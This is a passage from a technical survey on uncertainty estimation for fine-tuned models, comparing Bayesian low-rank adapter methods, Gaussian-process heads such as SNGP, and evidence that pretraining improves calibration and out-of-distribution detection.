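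Most later methods therefore learn the distribution during fine-tuning, and they differ mainly in which part of the adapter they make random. Below, W₀ is the frozen weight matrix, W = W₀ + BA is the adapted one, and the rank r is the smaller dimension of B and A, usually 8.

### A Gaussian over one matrix

BLoB makes A random and leaves B as an ordinary matrix. At each training step it draws fresh Gaussian noise E and uses

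W = W₀ + B(M + Ω ∘ E)

where M is the mean of A, Ω holds a standard deviation for each entry of A, and ∘ multiplies entry by entry. Training adjusts B, M and Ω together to minimise

−log p(answers | sampled weights) + (‖M‖² + ‖Ω‖²)/(2σ_p²) − Σ log Ω_ij

This approach is called variational inference. Apart from a constant, the terms after the first are the KL divergence, which measures how far the learned Gaussian is from a prior with mean zero and standard deviation σ_p. Without the data, every entry of Ω would settle at σ_p. The first term shrinks the noise where it makes the answers worse, so weights that matter little stay noisy. The objective also pulls M towards zero, which the training behind Laplace-LoRA did not do.

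Wang and colleagues keep B free of noise because LoRA starts B at zero, so that fine-tuning begins from the unchanged pretrained model. Noise in B would disturb the model's output from the first step. Noise in A has no effect while B is zero, and its effect grows as B grows.

For a new question, BLoB draws ten versions of A, runs the model with each, and averages the probabilities. Samplawski and colleagues tested it on Qwen2.5-7B. On small Winogrande, BLoB had an ECE of 7.9% and an NLL of 0.51, compared with 20.1% and 1.94 for plain fine-tuning, with almost the same accuracy. On ARC-Challenge, the ECE was 4.0% with BLoB, 10.1% with plain fine-tuning, and 37.9% with Laplace-LoRA. Samplawski and colleagues did not compare any of these methods with temperature scaling.

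### Randomness in eight numbers

ScalaBL, the method that Samplawski and colleagues propose, uses far less randomness. The product BA is a sum of r simple matrices, each a column of B times a row of A. ScalaBL gives each of these components a random scaling factor:

W = W₀ + B diag(μ + s ∘ ε) A

Here ε is a vector of r standard Gaussian draws, and training fits B, A, the mean factors μ and their spreads s. The form comes from the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a rotation, a set of scaling factors and another rotation. At rank 8, each adapted matrix needs 16 extra numbers, for a total of 912 in Qwen2.5-7B, compared with about 1.6 million for BLoB.

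The results were only slightly worse than BLoB's, with an ECE of 8.9% on small Winogrande and 5.0% on ARC-Challenge. So eight random factors per matrix give most of the benefit of tens of thousands of random weights. The memory saving is small, because BLoB's extra 1.6 million numbers take up about 6 megabytes at four bytes each, while the model takes up around 15 gigabytes. Both methods also need ten runs of the model per question.

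ScalaBL did fit on the 32-billion-weight model, but that model had less overconfidence to remove. Plain fine-tuning gave an ECE of 12.9% on small Winogrande, which ScalaBL lowered to 10.9% and BLoB to 7.5%. On OpenBookQA, plain fine-tuning already gave an ECE of 2.2%, and both methods were slightly worse.

Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, replace the scaling factors with on-off switches. Their method, DALorRA, uses

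W = W₀ + B diag(z) A

where each entry of z is 1 with a learned probability and 0 otherwise. A prior pulls these probabilities towards a common value. Because a switch that jumps between 0 and 1 has no useful gradient, training uses a smooth substitute that usually lies close to one of the two. The method adds a single number per switch, or 520 for Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-weight model from Meta. Learning the probabilities helped: switching off a fixed number of components at random worked less well, even with the best choice of number.

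On Llama-3.1-8B, DALorRA lowered the ECE on small Winogrande from 17.0% to 7.8%, and on ARC-Challenge from 16.4% to 5.6%. BLoB reached 8.8% and 5.9% on the same tests. The differences between the two methods are about as large as the variation between training runs, so they give little reason to prefer switches to a Gaussian. Zhang and colleagues did not compare with temperature scaling either.

Both research groups also fine-tuned models on OpenBookQA and tested them on university-level chemistry questions. Plain fine-tuning had an ECE of 23.3% on Qwen2.5-7B and 32.5% on Llama-3.1-8B. The Bayesian methods did much better, but BLoB, ScalaBL and DALorRA still had an ECE between 14% and 17%, so substantial miscalibration remained on these unfamiliar questions.

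### A sparse Gaussian process

*Bayesian-LoRA* borrows from sparse Gaussian processes, which use a small set of "inducing" variables to control a much larger random object. Each adapter matrix gets its own small random matrix U, which was 9 by 9 in the main tests:

A = P_A U_A Q_A + noise, B = P_B U_B Q_B + noise

Training fits the projections P and Q, the size of the noise and the distribution of each U. That distribution starts as a Gaussian and then passes through a normalizing flow, a learned reversible transformation that can give it other shapes. Removing the flow lowered accuracy on OpenBookQA from 81.6% to 79.0%. With almost all the randomness removed, the method gave nearly the same accuracy, ECE and NLL as plain LoRA, as the theory predicts.

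This comparison does include temperature scaling. On Llama-2-7B and small Winogrande, plain fine-tuning had an ECE of 30.8%, temperature scaling 12.8% and Bayesian-LoRA 4.9%. On ARC-Challenge, temperature scaling had the lower ECE, at 4.6% compared with 9.2% for Bayesian-LoRA. Across all six tasks, Bayesian-LoRA had a lower ECE than temperature scaling on four and a lower NLL on four, but not the same four. On small Winogrande, its NLL was 0.79, compared with 0.68 for temperature scaling and 0.69 for giving each answer 50% every time, so it made some very confident mistakes despite its low ECE.

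It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the Gaussian process. The researchers used label smoothing, which trains the model towards targets short of full certainty and so lowers confidence by itself. They say all methods shared the same training settings. But their figures for both versions of Laplace-LoRA on small Winogrande are identical to those that Yang and colleagues published in 2023 for a λ chosen on held-out data, so those baselines probably had no label smoothing.

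### Changing the optimizer, or nothing at all

IVON (Improved Variational Online Newton) puts the Gaussian into the optimizer. Cong, Daheim and colleagues applied it to low-rank adapters in 2024. Optimizers such as Adam already keep a running statistic for each weight to set its step size. IVON keeps a running estimate h of the curvature and uses it for the variance as well. At each step it draws

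θ = m + σ ∘ ε, with σ² = 1/(N(h + δ))

where θ contains all the entries of A and B, m is their current mean, N is the number of training examples and δ is the strength of the weight penalty. It computes the gradient at the perturbed weights θ, then updates m and h. A developer can use m alone at test time or average over several draws.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models*, go the other way and leave training alone. They take a finished adapter and look for the largest amount of noise that it tolerates. To spread the noise evenly, they first write B as U diag(d) Vᵀ, its singular value decomposition, and regroup the adapter into B′ = U diag(d) and A′ = VᵀA, which have the same product as before. They then use

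W = W₀ + B′(A′ + N), where row i of N has standard deviation σ_q/d_i

Column i of B′ has length d_i, so the division gives every direction the same amount of noise in the full weight matrix. The only unknown is σ_q, which all layers share. A binary search finds the value at which the NLL on a reference dataset, which can be the training set, changes by 0.3%. Another rule allows a 1% change in accuracy.

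Shi and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this search is equivalent to a form of variational inference in which the tolerance, in effect, sets the strength of the prior. But if an adapter has memorised its training set and reached an NLL of 0.01, a fixed tolerance of 0.3% is only 0.00003, which leaves little room for noise just where the model is likely to need it. Shi and colleagues suggest a larger tolerance for overfitted adapters, but someone then has to choose it. The method still did well in tests by Zhang and colleagues, with an ECE of 8.2% on small Winogrande, although accuracy fell from 77.9% to 74.7%.

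C-LoRA (contextual LoRA) adds small modules that let the uncertainty depend on the question. In the same tests, it barely lowered the ECE on small Winogrande, to 16.8%, and took about three times as long to train as plain LoRA. Ensembles of separately trained adapters lower confidence only where their members disagree, and three overfitted adapters often agree. On Qwen2.5-7B, an ensemble of three lowered the ECE on small Winogrande only from 20.1% to 19.1%. On the 32-billion-weight model, however, the ensemble often had the best results of any method.

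The resource requirements in the table are for Llama-3.1-8B at rank 8, except that the parameter count for Bayesian-LoRA is for Llama-2-7B at rank 9. Plain LoRA trains about 4.5 million parameters.

| Method | What is random | Extra numbers | Does training change? | Model runs per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace-LoRA | A and B | None trained | No | 1, plus gradients for every option |
| BLoB | A | 2.1 million | Yes | 10 |
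| ScalaBL | 8 scaling factors per matrix | 1,040 | Yes | 10 |
| DALorRA | 8 switches per matrix | 520 | Yes | 10 |
| Bayesian-LoRA | A and B, through small matrices | 0.42 million | Yes | 2 to 4 |
| IVON | A and B | 4.5 million variances | Only the optimizer | 1, or several draws |
| Training-free | A, after regrouping | 1 noise scale | No | 10 |
| C-LoRA | Noise that depends on the question | 0.58 million | Yes | 10 |
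| Ensemble of three | Choice of adapter | 8.9 million | No, but it runs three times | 3 |

For most developers, the last column matters more than the third. Zhang and colleagues found that evaluation took about ten times as long with BLoB as with plain LoRA, and six to eight times as long with DALorRA. When they replaced DALorRA's random switches with their average values, which needs only one run, calibration remained competitive. This suggests that part of the benefit comes from how these methods train the adapter, rather than from averaging over random versions of it.

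### Choosing the prior before fine-tuning

BLoB, the training-free method and DALorRA randomise quite different quantities, yet their ECEs on small Winogrande were within about one percentage point of each other. The strength of the prior may matter more than which quantity is random. Yang and colleagues chose that strength after training, by maximising the evidence, and the resulting predictions were sometimes far too uncertain. Kuśmierczyk and colleagues estimate it from the pretrained model and the task data before fine-tuning.

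Their prior gives every entry of A and B a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. One entry of BA is a sum of r products, each an entry of B times an entry of A. Each product has variance σ² × σ² = σ⁴, and the products are independent, so the entry has variance

θ = rσ⁴

Different entries of BA are uncorrelated. To find out what this does to the model's output f, Kuśmierczyk and colleagues expand it to second order in the update Δ, which lists the entries of BA:

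f(x; Δ) ≈ f(x; 0) + g·Δ + ½ΔᵀHΔ

where g and H are the first and second derivatives with respect to the adapted weights. Averaging over the prior shifts the output by ½θ times the sum of H's diagonal entries, and gives it a variance of θ‖g‖². The outputs for two inputs x and x′ have a covariance of θ(g·g′). Rank and scale appear in all three results only through θ. For example, rank 4 with σ = 0.1 and rank 64 with σ = 0.05 both give θ = 0.0004, so to this order they are the same prior. They differ only in finer details, such as how often the prior produces extreme updates.

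In practice, LoRA multiplies BA by a constant α/r, which changes θ to α²σ⁴/r. Solving for the prior precision λ = 1/σ² gives

λ = α / √(θr)

If a particular θ suits the data and α stays fixed, the best λ is inversely proportional to the square root of the rank, so going from rank 4 to rank 64 should divide it by four.

Kuśmierczyk and colleagues estimate θ from the pretrained model's errors on the training examples. A single update has to correct all these errors, so if a large update is needed, examples with similar gradients should have similar errors. For two different examples with gradients g and g′, the expected product of their errors is about θ(g·g′), and a least-squares fit over all pairs gives θ. The calculation took at most 40 seconds for RoBERTa-large, while fine-tuning took 30 to 40 minutes.

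The expansion is accurate only for small changes. In a small test network, the predicted variance was within 2% of the true variance at rank 8 and above, as long as the average output variance stayed below 0.003. A variance of 0.003 corresponds to moving a probability by about five percentage points, and fine-tuning often moves probabilities much further. At larger variances, the estimated λ tends to be too high, which makes the model too confident.

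The square-root rule also failed on fine-tuned models. On AG News, the λ with the lowest validation NLL fell from 2,512 at rank 4 to 158 at rank 64, a factor of 16 rather than the 4 expected under the rule. The discrepancy arises because Laplace-LoRA's linear approximation drops the product of the changes in A and B. Under the prior, the adapter's update consists entirely of that product, whose variance is proportional to 1/(rλ²). The remaining linear terms have variance proportional to 1/(rλ), so λ must fall as 1/r to keep it constant. With the estimated λ, NLL on AG News rose from 0.37 at rank 4 to 0.49 at rank 64, while the best λ at each rank gave about 0.30.

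Even so, the estimate was much better than having no prior or choosing λ by the evidence. It gave a lower NLL than the plain weights in all 46 runs, and than the λ chosen by the evidence in all 35 runs with up to 1,024 examples. It also helped to detect unfamiliar inputs. When the model was trained on 64 examples from AG News and film reviews were the OOD inputs, the λ chosen by the evidence did worse than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.36, compared with 0.86 for the estimated λ.

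With 256 or more examples, temperature scaling of the plain weights gave a lower NLL than the estimated prior in 11 of 12 comparisons across the four tasks. With 64 examples, only 13 were available for fitting the temperature, and the results were erratic. On one set of film reviews, temperature scaling raised the NLL from 0.94 to 1.30, while the estimated prior lowered it to 0.48. The estimated prior is therefore most useful when there are too few examples to hold some out for fitting a temperature.

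### Training with the prior

In all these tests, the researchers trained the adapter without a prior and used λ only after training, as Yang and colleagues did. In another experiment, they added the penalty ½λ‖w‖² to the training loss, where w contains all the adapter weights and λ is the value estimated in advance.

This largely fixed the evidence rule. The rule gave values of λ orders of magnitude below the estimate for adapters trained without a prior, but close to the estimate for adapters trained under the prior, where it also matched the estimate's NLL and calibration. Training under the prior satisfies the evidence formula's assumption that the trained weights are at the peak of the posterior. The result supports the view that Laplace-LoRA's extreme underconfidence on some tasks came from the missing penalty rather than the Laplace approximation.

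Including the penalty in training also made the plain weights well calibrated, so the choice of λ afterwards mattered much less, and all the methods reached a similar NLL. Accuracy fell on the smallest training sets because the penalty kept the adapter close to the pretrained model. With about a thousand examples or more, accuracy hardly changed.

An ordinary weight penalty may therefore provide much of the calibration that these methods offer, with a single run of the model per question, but the penalty has to be strong enough. Samplawski and colleagues tested a weight decay of 0.01 as a baseline, and ECE on small Winogrande was 20.0% with it and 20.1% without it. For AG News at rank 8, the estimated λ was 2,362 with 819 training examples, or a penalty of about 2.9 per example. Optimizers apply weight decay in different ways, so the two numbers are not strictly comparable, but a gap of that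 size could explain why the weaker penalty had almost no effect. Kuśmierczyk and colleagues ran their experiment only on RoBERTa-large, which has a few hundred million weights, so it is still unclear whether the same penalty would work as well on models with billions.

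## The case for Gaussian-process heads on pretrained encoders

When Yang and colleagues applied the Laplace approximation to every adapter, almost none of the resulting uncertainty came from the last layer. A Gaussian-process head still focuses on that layer, but replaces it with one whose uncertainty grows as an input's features move away from those of the training data. The rest of the network, the encoder, keeps a single set of weights, so each prediction takes only one run of the model.

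The best-known version is Google's spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP). *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin et al., 2020) introduced it, and *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (Liu, Padhy et al., 2022) revised it and tested it more widely.

### Why confidence should depend on distance

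Users of a weather chatbot will also ask it about other things, and its training data contain no evidence about how to classify those questions. Liu and colleagues therefore look for the prediction with the smallest worst-case loss. Suppose a two-class model gives an unfamiliar input probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If the second class is correct, the NLL is 2.30. With probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, it is 0.69 whichever class is correct. With K classes, the worst-case loss is smallest when each class gets a probability of 1/K.

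Let q be the probability that an input x comes from the same domain as the training data. The best worst-case prediction is then

p(y|x) = q · p_model(y|x) + (1 − q) · 1/K

If a two-class model has a confidence of 0.95 and q is 0.4, its confidence should be lowered to 0.68. The proof covers NLL and a broad family of related scores.

Ordinary training provides p_model but not q. An ordinary output layer's confidence depends on how far the features lie from the boundary between classes, not on how close they are to the training examples.

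The step from q to distance is less rigorous. The theorem takes q as given, and distance from the training data is only one way to estimate it. The 2020 paper defines this distance as the average squared distance to all the training examples. If half the examples lie at −10 and half at 10, the average is 200 at the examples themselves but only 100 at the empty midpoint, which therefore counts as the closest point on the line to the training data. Gaussian processes avoid this problem because their variance depends mostly on nearby examples.

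Assuming the worst case can also be too pessimistic. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some unfamiliar inputs resemble a known class, as a pickup truck resembles the class "truck". A uniform prediction for such inputs would discard useful information.

### How the head works

The head uses a kernel, a function that measures how similar two feature vectors h and h′ are:

k(h, h′) = exp(−‖h − h′‖²/2)

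The kernel measures the similarity between two inputs, and its value is 1 at distance 0, 0.61 at distance 1 and 0.01 at distance 3. The logits for a new input depend on its similarity to the training examples. Far from all of them, the average logits return to zero and each class gets a probability of 1/K, as in the radial basis function networks that Hein and colleagues described. The variance of the logits also rises to its maximum there.

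An exact Gaussian process needs the similarity of every pair of training examples. For the 1.2 million images of ImageNet, that means about 1.4 trillion numbers. SNGP approximates the kernel with random Fourier features:

Φ(h) = √(2/D) · cos(Wh + b)

The entries of W and b are random and stay fixed. The inner product of Φ(h) and Φ(h′) is close to k(h, h′), and the logit of class k is Φ(h)·β_k. Training fits the vectors β_k together with the encoder. With the D of 2,048 used in the language experiments, the approximate similarity of two distant points fluctuates around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.02, so the logits far from the data vary slightly around zero instead of converging to it.

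A Laplace approximation then provides the covariance of the β vectors:

Σ⁻¹ = I + Σₙ pₙ(1 − pₙ) ΦₙΦₙᵀ

The sum is over the training examples, and computing it takes one pass through the data. At D = 2,048, the matrix has about 4.2 million entries, regardless of the encoder's size. Unlike Laplace-LoRA, SNGP needs no gradients at prediction time.

With many classes, SNGP uses a single matrix for all of them and sets pₙ to the highest class probability. This gives a lower bound on the covariances of the separate classes, although the 2022 paper calls it an upper bound. The top class always has the largest p(1 − p), so using its value for every class makes the covariance too small. With probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, for example, p(1 − p) is 0.09 for the top class and 0.0475 for each of the others.

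For a new input, the variance of the logits is v = ΦᵀΣΦ. A mean-field formula, closely related to the probit formula, then adjusts the logits:

probabilities = softmax( logits / √(1 + (π/8)v) )

This is a temperature that differs from input to input. If one logit leads the other by 4, the confidence is 0.98 when the variance v is 0 and 0.97 when v is 1. A variance of 20 would lower it to 0.79. The basic kernel has a maximum variance of 1, so the formula has little effect on its own.

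The 2022 version of SNGP therefore adds an amplitude that scales the variance. Liu and colleagues fit it by minimising the NLL on held-out in-distribution data, and note that it works much like the temperature in temperature scaling. It barely changes which inputs get the highest uncertainty, so it matters for calibration rather than OOD detection. SNGP's calibration results depend partly on this fitting step, which the plain networks in the comparisons did not get.

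### Feature collapse

A Gaussian-process head can only measure distances between the encoder's features. If the encoder gives an unfamiliar input the same features as a training example, a problem called feature collapse, the head treats that input as familiar. For example, an encoder trained only to distinguish "move my money" from "check my balance" might give "move my dentist appointment" the same features as "move my money".

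Suppose all the training inputs lie near (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and the first coordinate determines the class. The encoder can discard the second coordinate without making any training errors. The unfamiliar input (1, 10) then has the same features as (1, 0), so their similarity is 1 and the head is fully confident.

SNGP relies on residual blocks to keep different inputs apart. Each block adds its result to its input, giving h(x) = x + g(x). To erase the second coordinate, g would have to subtract all of it, so g would have to change as fast as its input. If g can change at most α times as fast, with α below 1, the distance between two points after the block is between 1 − α and 1 + α times the distance before it. With α = 0.9, the points (1, 10) and (1, 0), which start 10 apart, stay at least 1 apart.

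Spectral normalization limits α. After each training step, it estimates the largest singular value of every weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. If this value exceeds a limit c, the method scales the matrix down so that the value equals c.

The guarantee becomes very weak in deep networks because the factors for each block multiply. With α = 0.9, twelve blocks can shrink a distance by a factor of a trillion or stretch it about 2,200 times. The guarantee still rules out exact collapse, but the kernel's output would be practically the same for a distance of 0.00000000001 as for zero. In the image experiments, Liu and colleagues also set c to 6, a value the theorem doesn't cover, because smaller limits hurt the accuracy of convolutional layers.

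The experimental evidence for spectral normalization is mixed. On two-dimensional test problems, a 12-block network with a Gaussian-process head but no spectral normalization remained confident near a cluster of unfamiliar points. With spectral normalization, its uncertainty looked much like that of an exact Gaussian process.

In the 2020 paper's image experiments, adding normalization to the head lowered the ECE on CIFAR-10 from 2.9% to 1.8%. In the 2022 experiments, however, nearly all of the improvement over the plain network came from the head. The ECE on CIFAR-10 was 1.7% with or without normalization, compared with 2.8% for the plain network, and the AUROC for detecting house numbers was 0.960 with normalization and 0.964 without. On CIFAR-100, normalization lowered the ECE only from 3.4% to 3.0%, compared with 10.7% for the plain network.

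*A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026) found a larger difference between SNGP and deep kernel learning, which also puts a Gaussian process on learned features. The correlation between estimated uncertainty and a reference measure of the model's excess risk was 0.65 for a version of SNGP and 0.38 for deep kernel learning. But the two methods have different output layers, and SNGP's spectral normalization also regularises the network, so we can't tell from the gap alone whether it comes from preserving distances.

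### BERT and out-of-scope requests

The main language experiment used BERT-base, a pretrained text encoder with about 110 million weights, to identify what a user wants from a digital assistant. The CLINC dataset has 150 example sentences for each of 150 services, and 1,500 out-of-scope sentences that match none of them. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the model only on in-scope sentences, then tested whether its uncertainty separated in-scope from out-of-scope sentences.

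The table gives averages over ten training runs. The prediction times come from the 2020 paper, and the SNGP ensemble results come from the 2022 paper, which repeats the other figures.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | ECE (%) | AUROC | Milliseconds per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BERT | 96.5 | 2.4 | 0.897 | 10.4 |
| Spectral normalization only | 95.4 | 3.7 | 0.922 | 17.4 |
| Gaussian-process head only | 95.9 | 7.5 | 0.941 | 18.9 |
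| SNGP (both) | 96.6 | 1.4 | 0.969 | 17.4 |
| Dropout at test time, ten runs | 96.1 | 2.1 | 0.938 | 85.6 |
| Ensemble of ten | 97.5 | 1.3 | 0.964 | 84.5 |
| Ensemble of SNGP models | 97.4 | 0.9 | 0.973 | – |

SNGP detected out-of-scope requests much better than plain BERT. When comparing an in-scope request with an out-of-scope one, it misranked about 3% of pairs, while BERT misranked 10%. The ensemble of ten did about as well as SNGP but took almost five times as long per sentence.

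An ensemble of SNGP models did even better. This fits the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026), which finds that the strongest uncertainty estimates come from methods that combine several different solutions for the whole network. A single encoder with a Gaussian-process head cannot represent disagreement between encoders.

SNGP took 67% longer than plain BERT, although the 2020 paper describes its latency as similar to a single ordinary network's. Much of this extra time may be avoidable, because BERT with spectral normalization alone was just as slow, and a normalized matrix should take no longer to use than the original, which is the same size.

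The calibration results are harder to interpret because the researchers computed ECE on in-scope and out-of-scope sentences together, and an out-of-scope sentence has no right answer among the 150 services. The NLL figures are even harder to interpret. Plain BERT classifies 96.5% of in-scope sentences correctly, yet its NLL is 3.56, not far below the 5.01 that a uniform guess would give. If its errors on those sentences explained the figure, each would need an NLL of about 100, which means a probability of around 10⁻⁴⁴ for the right answer.

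Differences in training may also have favoured SNGP. Liu and colleagues trained it for 40 epochs (passes through the data), while what they call the original BERT model used 150 epochs and twice the step size. If the plain baseline followed the longer schedule, some of its overconfidence may have come from the extra training. The comparison also omits temperature scaling. These problems affect the calibration results more than the AUROC, which depends only on how the model ranks sentences.

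### What pretraining contributes to the distance argument

In the BERT experiment, the researchers applied spectral normalization only to the pooler, a dense layer that processes the final vector of a special token standing for the whole sentence. Its 768 by 768 matrix has about 590,000 entries, roughly 0.5% of BERT's weights. They left the transformer layers alone because they believed that BERT already preserved distances after pretraining and that further constraints might harm its accuracy and calibration.

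The theorem about residual blocks doesn't cover the pooler, which has no skip connection. Capping the largest singular value of the pooler's matrix limits how much it can stretch distances, but the matrix can still shrink some directions to zero. So the normalization did nothing to guarantee that different sentences would keep different features, and any such protection had to come from pretraining.

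Normalizing the pooler still improved the Gaussian-process head, raising its AUROC from 0.941 to 0.969 and lowering its ECE from 7.5% to 1.4%. One possible reason is that the pooler passes its result through tanh, which squeezes large values towards −1 or 1. Large weights would push many different sentences towards the same extreme values, and normalization makes this less likely by limiting the weights. If this is the reason, the benefit would not come from the distance preservation in the theorem.

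It is also unclear what distance a language model's encoder should preserve. Adding "not" to a sentence can reverse its meaning, while a paraphrase can change every word and keep the meaning. Liu and colleagues argue that limiting how much the encoder stretches or shrinks distances in general still gives some protection to distances in meaning. They also say that pretraining can teach a model which differences matter, and that spectral normalization gives a looser guarantee but needs no outside data.

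For a pretrained transformer, the case for SNGP therefore depends mostly on the Gaussian-process head. The head needs features that separate unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones, and pretraining has to create that separation. This brings the case for SNGP closer than it first appears to the view that pretraining itself makes models cautious. If the features already separate the inputs, a developer could also measure distances in them directly, without modifying the pretrained model.

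### Changes to attention, and probes on hidden states

Applying SNGP's distance argument to a whole transformer would also require limiting how fast attention's output can change. Standard attention compares tokens using dot products, so this rate has no limit unless the size of the inputs is bounded, even when the weight matrices are small.

In 2023, Ye and colleagues proposed replacing the dot product in attention with a similarity based on the distance between tokens, and limiting how fast the output can change. The same year, Chen and Li treated the output of each attention head as the prediction of a sparse Gaussian process, which gives it a variance as well as a mean. Their method needs the same projection for queries and keys, the two sets of vectors that attention compares. Pretrained transformers normally use the dot product and learn separate projections, so neither proposal is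 simple to add to an existing model.

Other researchers leave the language model unchanged and fit statistical models to its hidden states, the vectors it computes at each layer. In one version, *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?* (2025) fits one set of Gaussian models to hidden states from correct answers and another to those from incorrect answers. A simple classifier then estimates whether a new answer is right, based on how well each set fits it. Using only the generated answer's hidden states worked better than using an average that also included the question's.

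Unlike a Gaussian-process head, such probes need examples of right and wrong answers. They also don't make confidence fall as an input moves away from the training data. An input far from that data could still resemble the correct answers more than the incorrect ones, and the probe would then assign it high confidence.

### Plex: larger transformers and efficient ensembles

*PLEX* (Tran, Liu and colleagues, 2022) tested Gaussian-process heads on larger pretrained transformers. The vision models, pretrained on up to 4 billion images, had about 22, 87 and 325 million weights. The text models had about 77, 250 and 880 million weights and were versions of T5, a Google model pretrained on web text.

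The researchers applied BatchEnsemble, an efficient form of ensemble whose members share most of their weights and differ only by small adjustments, to some of the later layers. They also replaced the output layer with either SNGP's Gaussian-process head or a heteroscedastic head, which models noise in the labels, such as disagreement between people who label an ambiguous photograph. They do not list spectral normalization among the components.

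For the text models, BatchEnsemble with a Gaussian-process head had the best average rank across 54 measurements, with BatchEnsemble alone close behind. Adding the head improved results only slightly on two of the three training tasks, judging whether one sentence follows from another and identifying what a user wants. On the third, detecting toxic comments, dropout at test time did best.

For the vision models, BatchEnsemble with the heteroscedastic head had the best average rank across 139 measurements, so the recommended vision model doesn't include the Gaussian-process head. Average ranks don't show how large the differences are, and many of the measurements concern accuracy or learning from few examples rather than uncertainty.

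Tran and colleagues report that the full combinations improved calibration. For text, ECE fell by roughly 3 percentage points compared with an unmodified model, on both familiar and shifted data. For vision, ECE fell by about half on familiar images, where it was already below 2.5%, and by about 3 points on shifted images. These gains come from BatchEnsemble and the new head together, so they are at most an upper limit on what a Gaussian-process head contributed to the text models.

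Plex reports that, on ImageNet, adding a Gaussian-process head only for fine-tuning worked about as well as using it during pretraining too, while BatchEnsemble worked better when used in both stages. A developer who downloads a pretrained model can therefore get most of the benefit of a Gaussian-process head, but may miss part of BatchEnsemble's.

Among the text models, the modified version with 250 million weights was better calibrated on average than the unmodified version with 880 million, so the method mattered more for calibration than size did. Across tasks of all kinds, however, making a single model larger usually helped more than averaging four smaller ones.

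Pretraining quality was an even stronger predictor. Across the vision models, pretraining loss had a correlation of −0.98 with the overall score and −0.76 with the score on the uncertainty tests alone, so models with lower loss tended to do better on the later tests. Predictive performance had a correlation of 0.99 with the ability to detect images from unknown classes, but was only weakly related to calibration error. Better pretrained models were therefore better at recognising unfamiliar images, but not reliably better calibrated.

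## The case that pretraining already supplies caution on unfamiliar inputs

A classifier trained only on CIFAR-10 learns just ten kinds of object, so a house number is unlike anything in its training data, but a transformer pretrained on hundreds of millions of web images has had plenty of house numbers to learn from. On this view, very few realistic inputs are far from everything in the pretraining data, so a model's behaviour at extreme distances hardly matters. The pretrained features should also already separate house numbers from birds and trucks, which would let a classifier built on them give low confidence to a picture that fits none of its classes.

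A second argument, which applies to language models, is that pretraining scores every prediction by its negative log-likelihood over an enormous range of text, so habitual overconfidence would raise the loss and training should remove it. If both arguments are right, developers mainly need to avoid damaging the caution that pretraining produced, and don't need a distribution over weights or a special output layer.

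The first argument predicts good detection of unfamiliar inputs, and the second predicts good calibration. A model can have one without the other, as the Plex results showed.

### Detecting unfamiliar text

Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues provided the early evidence for text in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (2020). They trained classifiers to tell positive from negative film reviews, then measured the classifiers' confidence on text from five other sources, including newsgroup posts and sentences from translation datasets. They set a confidence threshold that caught 95% of the unfamiliar texts and measured the share of film reviews it wrongly flagged, which would be 95% for random guessing.

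Older models, which counted words or fed word vectors into a small network, were often no better than guessing at detecting unfamiliar text. When tested with newsgroup posts, they flagged close to 100% of the film reviews as unfamiliar, which means that they were more confident about the sentiment of posts on motorcycles and computer hardware than about that of actual reviews. BERT and the other pretrained transformers always beat guessing but were still far from perfect. For RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, confidence scores on film reviews overlapped considerably with those on sentences from translation data.

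Pretrained transformers also stayed accurate on unfamiliar text that did have a right answer. When Hendrycks and colleagues switched a sentence-similarity task to a different kind of text, an older network's score fell by more than 35%, while RoBERTa's rose slightly.

### Detecting unfamiliar images

*Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, 2021) uses a hard image task, with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as the outliers. The two datasets share no classes, but both contain small photographs of animals and vehicles. The best earlier method had an AUROC of 0.85. Fort and colleagues took vision transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a collection of about 13 million labelled photographs, and fine-tuned all their weights on CIFAR-100.

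They tried two strangeness scores. One was based on the model's confidence. The other, the Mahalanobis distance, measures how far an image's features φ are from the nearest class:

distance = min over classes c of ½(φ − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (φ − μ_c)

Here μ_c is the average of the features for class c, and S is the covariance of the features around these averages. Multiplying by S⁻¹ measures each gap in standard deviations. For example, a gap of 4 is two standard deviations in a direction where the standard deviation is 2, and eight where it is 0.5. The calculation needs only the features of the training images, so a developer can add it to a classifier that is already trained.

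The best model reached an AUROC of 0.92 with confidence alone and 0.96 with the Mahalanobis distance, so most of the improvement over 0.85 needed no special detection method. Fort and colleagues also sorted images by hand and estimated their own AUROC at 0.96.

They then trained the detector on one example of each outlier class, ten images in all. They fitted a linear classifier to the features, with ten extra classes for the outliers, and measured familiarity as the total probability of the original 100 classes. AUROC rose to 0.987. But those ten images came from the same classes used in the test, so the result shows that a developer can teach the model to spot a known kind of outlier with very few examples, and gives little evidence about outliers that nobody anticipated.

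Another experiment by Fort and colleagues suggests a gap in the pretraining argument, which is that good features don't guarantee cautious outputs. CLIP, an OpenAI model pretrained on 400 million captioned images, can classify an image without fine-tuning by comparing it with the names of the classes. With only the CIFAR-100 names, its AUROC for detecting CIFAR-10 images was 0.695. Adding the CIFAR-10 names raised it to 0.947. CLIP's features thus contained the information needed to separate the two datasets, but its confidence over the CIFAR-100 classes alone was a much weaker signal of which dataset an image came from.

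### Calibration of pretrained image models

Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that deep image classifiers were overconfident. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) tested 180 image models from 16 families and found that several newer families were both accurate and well calibrated. Vision transformers and MLP-Mixer, which replaces attention with simple feed-forward layers, were among the best. They remained better calibrated than older designs of similar accuracy even after temperature scaling.

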